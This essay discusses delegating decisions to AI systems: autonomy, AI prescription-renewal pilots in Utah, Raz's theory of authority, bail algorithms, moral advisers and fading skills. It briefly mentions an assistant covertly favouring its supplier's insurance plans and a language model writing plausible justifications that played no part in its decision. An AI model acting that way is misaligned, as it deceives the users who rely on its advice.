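Most people are more likely to delegate many small decisions than to hand over their whole lives at once. One example is a woman who has delegated sixty of them to an AI assistant. It filters her messages, reorders her food, accepts or declines invitations, and moves money between her accounts. She understood and agreed to each delegation and can cancel any of them in a minute.

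Suppose each of these jobs would take her ten minutes a week to do herself. Doing all sixty would take ten hours, and she has only three to spare, so she can take back at most eighteen. It is therefore a fallacy of composition to infer that she can revoke all the delegations together because she can revoke any one of them.

Her problem is worse than the arithmetic suggests, because the delegations depend on each other. She cannot easily answer her own messages without knowing what the assistant has already promised, or manage her money without knowing what it has ordered. Delegating also changes her. Kant describes people for whom tutelage has become almost second nature, who have grown fond of it and cannot for the present use their own reason because nobody ever let them try. Even if she keeps her skills, fondness alone may be enough to stop her from cancelling any of the delegations.

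Prunkl's test of voluntary and informed consent works for each of the sixty delegations but not for the total, which the person delegating never considered. Mill's standard handles the total better. He holds that a person exercises judgement, foresight and self-control in proportion to how much of his conduct he determines for himself, and no single delegation reveals that proportion. Historical accounts can also help, since on Christman's view one would ask whether the person delegating would accept the arrangement if she saw how it had grown. Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, similarly argues that tests of how people make choices are adequate once they include the past, present and future in which a choice emerges.

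People who can't take back everything they delegate haven't necessarily given up their autonomy. Nobody could take back everything they leave to doctors, farmers and the electricity grid. Buijsman and colleagues point out that people often give up autonomy in one task to gain it in pursuing larger goals. A programmer may not mind losing the ability to write code unaided if she produces better programs with an assistant. Buijsman and colleagues worry much more about people losing control over their decisions and values than about people losing the ability to do mental arithmetic. If the eighteen delegations that the woman can take back include the ones she cares about most, she still has a reasonable degree of autonomy.

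A narrower version of the forfeiture argument therefore holds. People give up autonomy when they hand over the judgement they would need to decide what to delegate. This can happen through a single reckless decision, but also gradually, through sixty reasonable ones. The woman with the assistant still has her autonomy as long as she knows which decisions she would want back. It would help if the assistant's permissions expired unless she renewed them, because she would have to look over the whole list occasionally. But someone with sixty permissions to renew will be tempted to approve them all without reviewing them, or to ask the assistant to do it.

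## Delegation as emancipation

The woman with sixty delegations made each one to get rid of something, such as an overflowing inbox or an hour of comparing energy tariffs. Emancipation means release from a constraint imposed by other people, necessity or one's own limits. Roman lawyers used the word for a father releasing a son from paternal power, and later campaigners used it for freeing serfs, slaves and women. People who see AI as a means of emancipation point out that many adults have the legal right to run their own lives but lack the time, money or expertise to make much use of it. On this view, a capable delegate lets them exercise that right.

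### Toil, and who gets the time

In the *Politics*, Aristotle imagines tools that do their own work on command, such as shuttles that weave and plectra that play the lyre. With such tools, craftsmen would not need assistants and masters would not need slaves. He offers this as an explanation of why households need slaves, not as a hope for the future, and he goes on to argue that some people are slaves by nature.

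Marx quotes the passage in *Capital* (1867) and remarks sarcastically that the ancients failed to see how well machinery could lengthen the working day. In his notebooks of the 1850s, the *Grundrisse*, he had argued that machines could cut the labour a society needs to a minimum and leave everyone time for art, science and their own development. But he thought machinery owned by capitalists has the opposite effect, because the owner of an expensive machine wants to run it for as many hours as possible.

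The same question arises over a doctor's paperwork. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes a pilot in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew routine prescriptions, a repetitive job that often slows clinics down. The office hopes to lighten clinicians' workload. Suppose the software saves a physician an hour a day. She might go home earlier, or her clinic might book three more patients into the hour. If it does, those patients benefit, and she may well prefer seeing them to renewing prescriptions, but she gains no free time. Whether she gains any depends on her contract and her bargaining power, which the software doesn't change. The argument from toil is therefore more convincing for unpaid work, such as household paperwork, because the person who hands it over usually keeps the time saved.

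The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh questions whether the idea of machine servants is emancipatory. Drawing on Hegel and Marx, he worries that replacing workers with robots continues the habits of thought that went with slavery, and that the technology remains tied to the exploitation of people. Aristotle's imagined self-working tools would indeed replace the servant and leave the master's position unchanged. If software has no interests of its own, serving cannot wrong it, so the worry about exploitation mainly concerns people, such as those who label data for low pay. Their treatment could offset much of the freedom that others gain. It is harder to see how a patient who has software renew her blood-pressure prescription is acting as a master.

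### The burden of choosing

Choosing can be a burden even when it involves little work. In *Choosing Not to Choose* (2014), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that people often have good reasons to leave a choice to someone else. They may be busy, know little about the subject, find it distressing, or not want to be responsible for the result. Sunstein regards making them choose anyway, for the sake of their autonomy, as a form of paternalism, because it overrides a choice they have already made.

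A man might start chemotherapy in the same week that he receives a list of forty health insurance plans. He could compare them himself, but would rather not use the hours when he feels well to do it. An assistant that knows his drugs and doctors could pick a plan for him. Sunstein favours first asking people whether they want to choose, and giving a default to those who decline. He also sees advantages in defaults that fit the individual, which AI makes much cheaper to produce.

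Sunstein accepts that choosing for oneself is sometimes better, because people learn what they like by choosing and may have good reason to distrust whoever would choose for them. If an insurer supplies the assistant and the assistant favours that insurer's plans, the man avoids choosing from the list but gets a worse plan, and he may never find out.

### What people want to keep

People often want to keep a choice, though calling it a burden assumes they want to be rid of it. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), the economists Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz measured how much people will pay to stay in charge. A participant acting as principal could choose a project herself or let another participant choose. Whoever chose also decided how much costly effort to put in, and more effort made the project more likely to succeed. The principal set the minimum effort the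 other participant would have to make for her to delegate. At that minimum, keeping the decision and delegating it should be worth the same to her.

Later, the principal put a cash value on the same two gambles, presented as plain lotteries with no decision attached. If she cared only about money, the two values would match. Principals valued the gamble from delegating about 17% more on average, so they had been giving up money to keep the decision. Most participants showed this preference. However, they were choosing whether to delegate to a person, and people may feel differently about delegating to software.

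In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults directly about AI between April and July 2026, using 45 scenarios from nine areas of life. Each respondent saw one randomly chosen scenario from each area, which produced 2,601 answers. The main question was how much of the task the respondent would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

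| Area of life | Average (0 to 4) | Wanted AI to do none | Wanted AI to do everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | 2.37 | not given here | 25.3% |
| Travel | 2.40 | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 31.8% | 10.0% |

In personal finance, nearly equal numbers of respondents wanted no automation and complete automation. Any single default would therefore suit one group and annoy the other, which supports Sunstein's advice to ask first.

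People who trusted the AI more wanted to delegate much more to it. With other factors held constant, each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with wanting 0.47 points more automation. Each extra point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling was associated with wanting 0.08 points less, so even the difference between no worry and extreme worry corresponded to only about a third of a point. Privacy worries made no separate difference. Respondents were only imagining these systems. All of them had used AI before and 62% felt positive about it, so the general public may be more reluctant to delegate.

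Wheeler and colleagues also conclude that people often want AI to do much of a task while they keep the final say. One respondent wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask before confirming any. Of the 2,156 written answers that the researchers could classify, 48% asked the AI to carry out the task itself, and only 8.8% explicitly kept review, approval or a final decision for the human. The question was about how the AI should do the task, so many people may have wanted the final say without thinking to mention it. Still, the written answers are weak evidence that most people want it.

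### A cheaper gatekeeper

Some constraints come from gatekeepers, people whose approval others need and who may be expensive, slow or prejudiced. A woman with stable high blood pressure may have to pay for an appointment to keep taking the pills she has taken for years. The rule that a clinician must renew her prescription protects patients from bad prescribing, but it also causes some of them to go without their medication.

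Utah is testing whether software can take over part of the gatekeeper's job by renewing prescriptions. State and federal law technically bar AI from this work, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah set the bar aside for the pilot, and the federal Food and Drug Administration has indicated that it will not step in. Doctronic's system can renew 191 common drugs, but it may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. Each renewal costs $4, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a note on the pilot by the law firm Dinsmore.

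In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle says 125,000 Americans die preventable deaths each year because people don't take their medication, and he attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions. These are the company's figures, and that difficulty includes being unable to afford the drugs, which a cheap renewal does not fix.

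The pilot reduces human review in stages. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a physician at first approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In phase two, a clinician reviews each renewal soon after the system issues it, and in phase three clinicians check a random sample. Fierce Healthcare instead reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in phase two. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that each group of medicines needs 250 prescriptions and the office's approval before it can advance. The original threshold was 250 prescriptions in total, which would have let a rarely prescribed drug advance on the basis of prescriptions for common ones.

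In the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review them agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It declined the other 28%, and physicians considered 31% of these refusals too cautious. Out of 1,000 requests, that makes about 65 renewals that the first physician did not endorse and about 87 refusals that a physician thought unnecessary. So the software was, if anything, slightly too strict. The sample was small and the data came from Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review. Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more requests, and it has a financial incentive to do so because it charges for renewals.

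In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot and complaining that they had learned of the agreement only after the fact. The state refused the next day, saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. Physicians could lose income from cheap renewals, but the state's answer covers only phase one, and the board's worry about renewals without clinical oversight applies mainly to the later phases. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

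A second pilot goes further by letting Nolla Health's AI write a patient's first prescription for acne, at prices starting from $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The AI may prescribe only low-risk skin treatments, and only to adults. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, two independent physicians must approve every prescription at first. The company can apply to move to weekly reviews of prescriptions already issued once physicians and the AI have agreed at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases, and the AI has never missed a rule that should have stopped it, such as the one excluding pregnant patients. Later, physicians audit at least 10% of cases each month.

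While two physicians check every acne prescription, the pilot may use more of their time than an ordinary appointment would. Patients may pay less, but physicians are just as scarce. That changes only when physicians check less, which also leaves patients less protected from mistakes. How much less they can check depends on the system's accuracy.

Utah may soon write this trade-off into law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft bill of 24 November that separates systems that act only after a clinician decides, systems that act first under an approved written protocol, and systems that diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review. A review is meaningful only if a licensed clinician assesses the system's output for that particular patient before the patient receives it, so checking one case in ten would leave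 the other nine without meaningful review.

Critics can fairly say that patients are exchanging one gatekeeper for another, since a company now sets the price and runs the system that decides whose renewals are approved. The pilots address this by letting patients ask for a human at any point without giving a reason, and Nolla's patients can consult a physician for free at any hour. As long as this works, a refusal from the software does the patient little harm. But if ordinary clinics stopped handling renewals because the software was cheaper, a patient it refused could end up worse off than before the pilot.

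### Help for people who cannot decide alone

When illness or disability prevents someone from making a decision alone, somebody else has traditionally made it for them. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) instead recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires states to give them access to the support they need to exercise it. Under supported decision-making, a helper explains the options and helps the person communicate, but the person decides.

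Suppose a man with a learning disability is choosing between two flats. A guardian would sign for whichever one the guardian thought best. An AI assistant could instead rewrite both tenancy agreements in short sentences, read them aloud as often as he likes, and draft his questions to the landlords. By delegating the reading and writing, he can make a decision that someone else used to make for him. But a summary may leave out something important, such as a ban on visitors, and he is less likely than most tenants to notice. He would still be wise to have someone he trusts look at the agreement.

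Support no longer works when a patient is unconscious. Advance care planning lets people state beforehand what treatment they would want, but a relative or friend often has to interpret those wishes later. Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) note in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* that human proxies misrepresent patients' wishes in about a third of cases, and that ageing societies have fewer relatives available to act as proxies. Six of their 15 participants could not name a proxy they trusted.

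The researchers built a prototype AI proxy on the language model GPT-4o. Participants, all aged 40 or over, entered their values, their goals for care, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then worked through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness with the family disagreeing. In each, they first said whether they would want resuscitation, then saw the AI's recommendation and reasons. Their answers and feedback went into the prompt for the next round.

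Participants agreed with the AI in 65 of 75 cases, or 87%. But in nine of those cases they had first chosen the opposite and changed their minds after reading its reasons. The AI therefore matched their original choice in only 56 cases, or 75%. For a proxy, the lower figure is more relevant, because an unconscious patient cannot read the reasons and change her mind. Comparing this result with human proxies' accuracy would be unreliable, because the AI had fresh answers from each participant and the study was very small.

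The nine changes of mind could mean that the AI helped people work out what they wanted, or that it talked them into something. A patient who has the conversation years before falling ill has time to find out which. Sim and colleagues report that some participants imagined the AI as a legal proxy defending their wishes against relatives, while others wanted it to help them clarify their values, or to act as a proxy whose decisions a human must approve. For someone with no relatives or friends to speak for her, even an imperfect record of her reasons may be better than a doctor's guess. That is a reason to give the doctor the record, which doesn't require letting the AI decide.

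### The right to send an agent

An agent can free its user from tedious websites only if the companies that run them give it access. Many companies forbid automated access in their terms of service, and Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies should need strong reasons to block an agent that a user has authorised.

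Those who see delegation as emancipation argue that an authorised delegate claims no new right of its own. If a user may search a shop's listings, and her agent does nothing there that she may not do, the agent is her way of exercising a right she already has, so blocking it amounts to blocking her. They compare this to refusing to hear the person who speaks for an incapacitated patient, which disregards the patient's own authority. They also compare the agent to a web browser, which users choose for themselves.

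A company might reply that it can stop a customer from lending her account to a friend, so it can stop her from lending it to an agent. Pattison and colleagues answer that the friend gets something he would otherwise have paid for, whereas the agent was never going to become a customer. This is mostly right, but the company that sells the agent profits from the access and may want to use it to collect data. Pattison and colleagues treat collecting training data for the developer as a breach of the user's authority, but this helps only if somebody can detect the collection.

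The comparison with a patient's proxy is also stronger for some users than for others. Most people whose shopping agent cannot get into a site can still shop there themselves, though it takes longer. But a man whose tremor stops him from using the site loses everything the agent could have done for him there. Screen readers, which the law has long protected, are a closer precedent for him than for a busy shopper.

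Under the proposal, the right is a presumption that a restriction can override if it actually serves its stated aim, no milder measure would achieve that aim, and its costs do not outweigh its benefits. Fraud, privacy, safety, server load and the wish to keep a support group for humans can all justify restrictions, but protecting a company's own agent from competition cannot. Agents must also identify themselves as authorised, and companies must disclose what they block.

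Load is a serious problem, since some platforms told the researchers that an agent may generate twenty times as much traffic as a human would for the same request. A right to visit a site does not obviously include a right to put twenty times the load on it, but charging agents or limiting how fast they make requests would be milder than banning them. Lost advertising revenue is a harder problem. Pattison and colleagues think it may not justify blocking agents, since users can already block advertisements. They suggest that agents could make small payments to publishers instead, though nobody knows whether the payments would arrive in time to keep small publishers in business. One of the six authors works for Imbue, an AI company, and AI companies would benefit from the proposed access.

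### When the argument holds

The emancipation argument holds for a person if she wants to be rid of the constraint, gets a real share of what its removal frees up, and can still get what she needs another way if the software fails or refuses her. The software must also act in her interest. A patient who pays $4 for a renewal and keeps her own doctor meets these conditions. If she gives up the doctor and the company then raises its price, she has exchanged her old constraint for dependence on the software's owner.

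Her release must not come mainly at somebody else's expense, either. Pattison and colleagues expect agents to give ordinary people the kind of help that the rich get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants. They also cite early evidence that when agents negotiate with each other, the less capable one predictably does worse. A tenant whose cheap agent negotiates rent with her landlord's expensive one may save an afternoon but get a worse deal than she would have got in person. Possible remedies include guaranteeing everyone a basic agent, or matching agents only with others of similar ability. Matching would be difficult to arrange when the landlord owns the only flat the tenant can afford.

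## When it is right to defer to a better decision-maker

The argument for deferring to an AI system that decides better than its user assumes that the system does decide better, and that the quality of the decision matters more than who makes it. Each assumption holds for only some decisions. A tenant whose AI agent bargains worse than she does should do her own bargaining. If the agent bargains better, it seems equally clear that she should leave the bargaining to it, provided that getting a good deal matters more than who negotiates it.

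### Raz's test for authority

Joseph Raz, who held that autonomy requires an adequate range of options, asks in *The Problem of Authority* what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that an authority is legitimate when it serves the people who follow it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) sets out three parts of Raz's view. The normal justification thesis concerns reasons that already apply to a person, such as a diabetic's reasons to keep her blood sugar steady. A doctor has authority over her if she would probably comply with those reasons better by treating his directives as binding than by judging for herself what they require. The dependence thesis says that the doctor must base his directives on her reasons. The pre-emption thesis says that she should let a directive replace her own weighing of those reasons.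 If she treats his advice as one consideration among many, and counts again the symptoms he has already considered, she will overrule him too often and lose much of the benefit of asking.

On this account, authority varies with the person and the kind of decision. A system that chooses painkillers better than most people has no authority over a pharmacist who chooses them better than it does, and that skill gives it no authority over anyone's choice of holiday.

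Raz adds an independence condition because, for some matters, deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. A team of government psychologists might be able to steer a man towards better friends than he would pick, but it would still be better for him to pick them himself. *The Service Conception* also discusses whether a person must be able to form a reliable belief that the conditions hold. This matters a lot with AI because a system can be better than its user at something without the user being able to tell.

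Stephen Darwall objects that the normal justification thesis gives authority to people who lack it. A client may do better by following her financial adviser's instructions, but she does not owe the adviser obedience, and the adviser has no standing to demand it. Raz replies that a person can have a duty to follow a directive without being answerable to whoever issued it. A defender of Raz can also say that the advice binds the client only if she wants the money. For AI systems, Darwall's objection does not matter if one reads the thesis more modestly, as a test of when people have good reason to follow a directive. A driver can have good reason to follow a navigation app even though its maker has no right to direct her.

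### A dose, a diet, a spouse and a sentence

A nurse has to set the dose of an antibiotic that damages the kidneys if the patient gets too much. She should give enough to clear the infection and no more, and nobody benefits from her working out the amount herself. If a system doses more accurately than she does, she should follow it. Some philosophers think it irrational to ignore the facts of a case because a directive is meant to replace them, and point out that she would have to examine those facts anyway to know when to make an exception. Raz answers that she need only look out for clear mistakes, so she can catch a tenfold overdose without recalculating every dose.

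Choosing a diet involves more kinds of reasons. Suppose a man with high cholesterol asks a system what to eat. It may predict far better than he can which foods will lower his cholesterol, and he can defer to it about that. But he also has reasons to enjoy his dinner, keep to his religion's rules and eat what his children eat. The system's advice is conditional, like the financial adviser's, because he may decide that lowering his cholesterol by two points is not worth giving up cheese. The independence condition applies only weakly here, so if he would rather not weigh cheese against cholesterol himself, he can tell the system roughly what he cares about and eat what it suggests.

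The independence condition matters most for the choice of a spouse. Tasioulas (2024) says in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* that people have reason to choose a life partner themselves even if they reasonably believe that a parent or a government data analyst has better judgement. He leaves open how to balance this against the reason to choose well. These reasons conflict less than they seem to. If a system finds that a woman's fiancé has two convictions for assaulting former partners, she can accept the finding once she has checked that it has the right man, and still decide for herself whether to marry him.

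In criminal sentencing, the judge would follow the system, but the defendant would serve the sentence. The normal justification thesis is met if following the system would help the judge comply better with the reasons that apply to judges, such as the sentencing law. The independence condition does little to protect the judge's discretion, because her wish to decide for herself is a poor reason to give anyone a worse sentence. Any strong objection to automated sentencing has to rest on what the defendant is owed, which Raz's two conditions do not cover. *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (Tasioulas, 2022) contrasts sentencing with cancer diagnosis, where people may care only about accuracy. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) separates the question of who may install such a system in a court from the question of whether its decisions are fair.

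### Testing whether the machine decides better

For some years, bail was a standard example of a decision that machines make better than people. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used New York City records from 2008 to 2013, which included about 758,000 cases with such a decision. They trained a model on facts in the file, such as the charge and the defendant's record, to estimate the chance that a defendant would fail to appear in court if released. New York told its judges to consider only that risk.

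The judges had released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to appear in court. In one simulation, following the model's ranking would have cut failures to appear, which the study counts as crime, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no more failures to appear.

These figures are estimates, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come to court. Suppose the model would release a man whom the judge jailed. His file may resemble those of defendants who did appear, but the judge may have seen him threaten a witness in the corridor, which his file doesn't record. An evaluation based only on files would then make the model look better than it is.

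Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of this problem by comparing lenient and stricter judges, who receive cases more or less at random. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were known, and had the model choose more of them to jail until the total share jailed matched a stricter judge's. Fewer defendants failed to appear under the model's choices than under the stricter judge's. The test can show whom else to jail but not whom to release. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, had to overcome the same gap in the data to measure whether bail algorithms discriminate.

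Part of the model's advantage came from the judges' mistakes. Kleinberg and colleagues report in the 2017 version of their paper that judges react to features of a case that carry no information about what the defendant will do. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations, and found that 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On Raz's piecemeal view, those judges should usually defer and the other 10% need not, but a judge cannot tell from her own confidence which group she is in.

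Forecasting contests are a cleaner test, because events settle every question regardless of what anyone predicted. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before (AFP, 2026, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a separate Metaculus comparison on questions from May to August, in which ten professional forecasters led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points. Few people forecast as well as the professionals, so most would probably improve their predictions by adopting those of the best systems.

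But predicting well is only part of deciding well. *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority* (Cyr, 2019) applies Raz's theory to governments and distinguishes theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, from practical authority, which gives them reasons to act. The Metaculus results are evidence of theoretical authority. A family that accepts a forecast of a 30% chance of flooding still has to decide whether living by the river is worth the risk.

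Other results from 2026, such as those for GPT-5 marking law exams and Doctronic renewing prescriptions, measure agreement with experts. Agreement can show that a system is about as good as the experts, but not that it is better, because every disagreement lowers its score.

### When no answer is correct

Some questions have no single right answer by which to judge who decides better. Tasioulas argues that values such as achievement and friendship have no common measure, so a choice between them may have several acceptable answers and no best one. Teaching may suit someone better than surgery without being their best possible career. In that case, a system that chooses teaching has picked one of several acceptable options, and it has not decided better than a person who picks another of them.

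Even when there is no best option, as in choosing a career, an AI system may be better than a person at parts of the decision. It may be better at spotting bad options, for example by working out that a man could never repay the loans for medical school. It may also apply his own priorities more faithfully than he does when he is tired. Both kinds of help still leave him something to choose. Tasioulas thinks people have good reason to keep such choices for themselves, since making them develops their tastes and characters.

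That reason carries less weight when an official chooses for somebody else. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call unwanted variation in judgements "noise". In one of their examples, from the American asylum system, one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%, though cases were assigned at random. Tasioulas objects that some apparent noise is acceptable variation between reasonable answers, and that Kahneman and colleagues treat bail too much as pure prediction, ignoring considerations such as the effect on a defendant's children. His objection may excuse a difference of a few months between two judges' sentences, but hardly one between 5% and 88% in asylum admissions. An asylum seeker gains nothing from the judge's freedom to express her character. A consistent algorithm would stop the outcome from depending on which judge hears the case, although it could also make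 the same mistake about everyone.

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh proposes a test for AI judges that doesn't require knowing the correct answer to a case. An AI judge would qualify if its written judgments persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as human judges' opinions do. This works as a minimum standard, but persuasiveness partly reflects writing skill, and a system can argue fluently for a bad result. The panel would therefore also need to compare the system's decisions across many similar cases.

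### Taking moral conclusions on trust

Many people find it odder to become a vegan solely because a philosopher friend says it is right than to take a doctor's word about a dose, even if the friend is right. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) brings together several explanations of what is wrong with this kind of moral deference.

Alison Hills's explanation is that he lacks understanding. Someone can tell him the conclusion, but he has to grasp for himself how the reasons support it. Until he does, he won't know what to think about leather or honey, and he can't justify his diet to anyone. Robert Howell and Roger Crisp emphasise virtue, which people acquire by practice and which requires acting for the right reasons. The man does the right thing, but it doesn't come from his own character. Iskra Fileva considers his community, whose members rely on each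 other to notice when priests, parents or philosophers are wrong. If he never uses his own moral judgement, he is free-riding on people who do. Fileva thinks this rules out deference in many cases, but not all.

Defenders of moral testimony, such as Paulina Sliwa, hold that there is nothing wrong in principle with relying on other people's moral judgement. For example, a woman who is furious with her brother over their mother's will might suspect that anger is distorting her sense of what is fair. It would be vain of her to insist on her own judgement while she is that angry. If she asks an old friend whether to contest the will and does as he says, she may not follow all his reasons, but her action has moral worth because she acts from a wish to be fair.

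This is a good reply to anyone who thinks moral deference is always wrong. It is a weaker reply to Hills, because the woman will need her friend again the next time she quarrels with someone. The reply also depends on her having grounds to trust him, which she has because she has watched him treat people fairly for twenty years. An AI system's moral judgment is harder to assess. She could compare its doses with patients' recoveries and its forecasts with events, but no event will show whether it was fair to contest the will. She would have to judge its moral record by her own moral views. She could test it on quarrels she has already thought through calmly, but that would give her much weaker evidence than a forecaster's score.

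### Advisers that answer and advisers that ask

An artificial moral adviser is an AI system that helps people with moral decisions. Landes and colleagues divide such advisers into authority machines, which tell users what to do, and inspiration machines, which help users work it out. Similarly, if someone tells a friend that it is raining, her knowledge depends on the speaker's reliability, but if he points to the window, she can see for herself.

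An "exhaustive" adviser makes the whole moral decision, and the user obeys. An "auxiliary" adviser recommends actions that fit values the user has entered or chosen, and warns of influences, such as bias, that could distort the user's judgement. Landes and colleagues regard both as authority machines. The auxiliary kind leaves users more to do, but it never prompts them to question the values they started with, so it helps selfish users pursue selfish aims efficiently.

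They prefer the "Socratic" adviser proposed by Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers, which asks users for their reasons, supplies relevant facts and points out contradictions or vague terms. They also like iSAGE, a proposed language model that would learn from a user's past views and decisions and help her see whether she is living by her own values. Such an adviser can be useful even if it is unreliable. In one of their examples, a biologist's colleague always jokes that she has messed up her statistics, and one day the joke prompts her to find a real mistake. The difficulty of checking a machine's moral record matters much less with this kind of adviser, because the user does not have to trust what it says.

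Landes and colleagues acknowledge that a question can still imply a verdict, as in "are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" Thinking is also tiring, and many people use an assistant to avoid it. The case for asking questions has a more basic weakness. Landes and colleagues define moral enhancement as an improvement in people's motives, and an adviser that only gives verdicts has almost no chance of achieving that. But if its verdict makes a landlord return a deposit he would have kept, his tenant is better off whether or not his motives improve. It seems reasonable for an adviser to give a plain answer when someone else is about to get hurt, and to ask questions when the user has time to think.

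Some people want an adviser that disagrees with them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and gave them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma. The first recommended the decision that the participant's values favoured and gave reasons that matched those values, the second recommended the same decision for different reasons, and the third shared the participant's reasons but recommended the opposite decision. Participants most often wanted to ask the third adviser, choosing it 40% of the time.

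When Park and colleagues had participants consider the advisers for new tasks, this preference weakened. Participants refused all three advisers 12% of the time when the task was only to consult one, and 38% of the time when the adviser would act for them. The tasks were hypothetical, and the study measured what people prefer, which may not be what helps them decide well. The pattern still makes sense, because an adviser that disagrees is useful when people can ignore it but much less useful when it is about to act for them, for example by sending their resignation letter.

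### Opaque decisions and missing reasons

It can be reasonable to follow a system with an excellent record even if no one, including its developers, can explain how it reaches its decisions. Doctors recommended aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and their patients were right to take it. A nurse can likewise follow a dosing system she cannot explain if it has done well with thousands of patients like hers. She should trust it less with an unusual patient, because without knowing its reasons she cannot tell whether what worked for the others applies to this one.

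People in court want reasons for a decision, and not only so that they can check the result. Tasioulas describes four ways an AI judge could fail to give them. There may be no explanation, or the explanation may be too technical for the defendant to follow. It may also be the wrong kind of explanation. One image classifier told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the picture, and a system that predicts patent verdicts from the names of the judges and law firms might be right very often without applying any law. Lastly, a system may produce a sound legal justification that played no part in its decision. This failure is especially easy to miss with language models, because they readily write plausible justifications.

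Tasioulas thinks a human judge would still offer more than an AI even if engineers solved all four problems. A judge can commit herself to the law, take responsibility for her decision and answer for it to the defendant. She and the defendant can also recognise each other as people who act on reasons, which Tasioulas calls reciprocity. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami found that offenders preferred a human judge to an algorithm even when they knew the human might make more errors. Dhami disagrees with their preference, but Tasioulas sees wisdom in it.

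Volokh answers that the result matters, not the process. Richard Susskind similarly warns against the "AI fallacy" of assuming that machines must copy how people work to do the same job. Others point out that human judges can be opaque too, and may write opinions that rationalise decisions they reached on other grounds. Tasioulas responds that human judges can at least live up to the ideal, though that does little to help someone whose judge did not. People chose the system's training data and decided to install it, so they can be held to account. Tasioulas accepts this but thinks that answering for a system in general differs from answering to one defendant for one sentence. That difference also matters for deciding who is responsible when a delegated decision goes wrong.

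Tasioulas does not claim that these values always outweigh accuracy or speed, and favours judging each proposed use separately. Each proposal should be compared with what people get now. According to figures Tasioulas cites from Susskind, courts in India have a backlog of 30 million cases and courts in Brazil 100 million, and fewer than half of the world's people live under the protection of the law. A shopkeeper who has waited nine years for a ruling on an unpaid bill has little reciprocity with her judge, and might gladly accept a machine's ruling next week if either side could appeal to a human. A man facing ten years in prison has more reason to insist on a human judge from the start.

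## Keeping the ability to decide

A right of appeal to a human judge is worth little if the judges have approved machine rulings for so long that they can no longer decide a case themselves. Anyone who delegates can run into the same problem. A man who lets an AI agent run his investments can take them back next month, while he still remembers how to choose a fund. In ten years he may have forgotten. The argument that delegation wears away autonomy in this way runs:

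1. Deciding well in a given field is a skill.
2. Skills fade without practice.
3. People who delegate decisions stop practising them.
4. People who have lost the skill can neither check the system's decisions nor take them back.
5. So a delegation that began as voluntary gradually stops being voluntary.

Buijsman and colleagues use "domain-specific autonomy" for a person's capacity to govern her own actions within one area of skill. They hold that it depends partly on skilled competence, the ability to make informed judgements in that area. A radiologist who can no longer read a scan unaided has lost some autonomy at work, but she can still run the rest of her life.

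Some evidence suggests that decision skills fade. Buijsman and colleagues cite research in which auditors who worked mainly with audit support software were worse at audit tasks than others with similar experience. In another study they cite, financial professionals said that as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers and about how to work without it. But the auditors may have differed in other ways, and the financial professionals were assessing their own knowledge.

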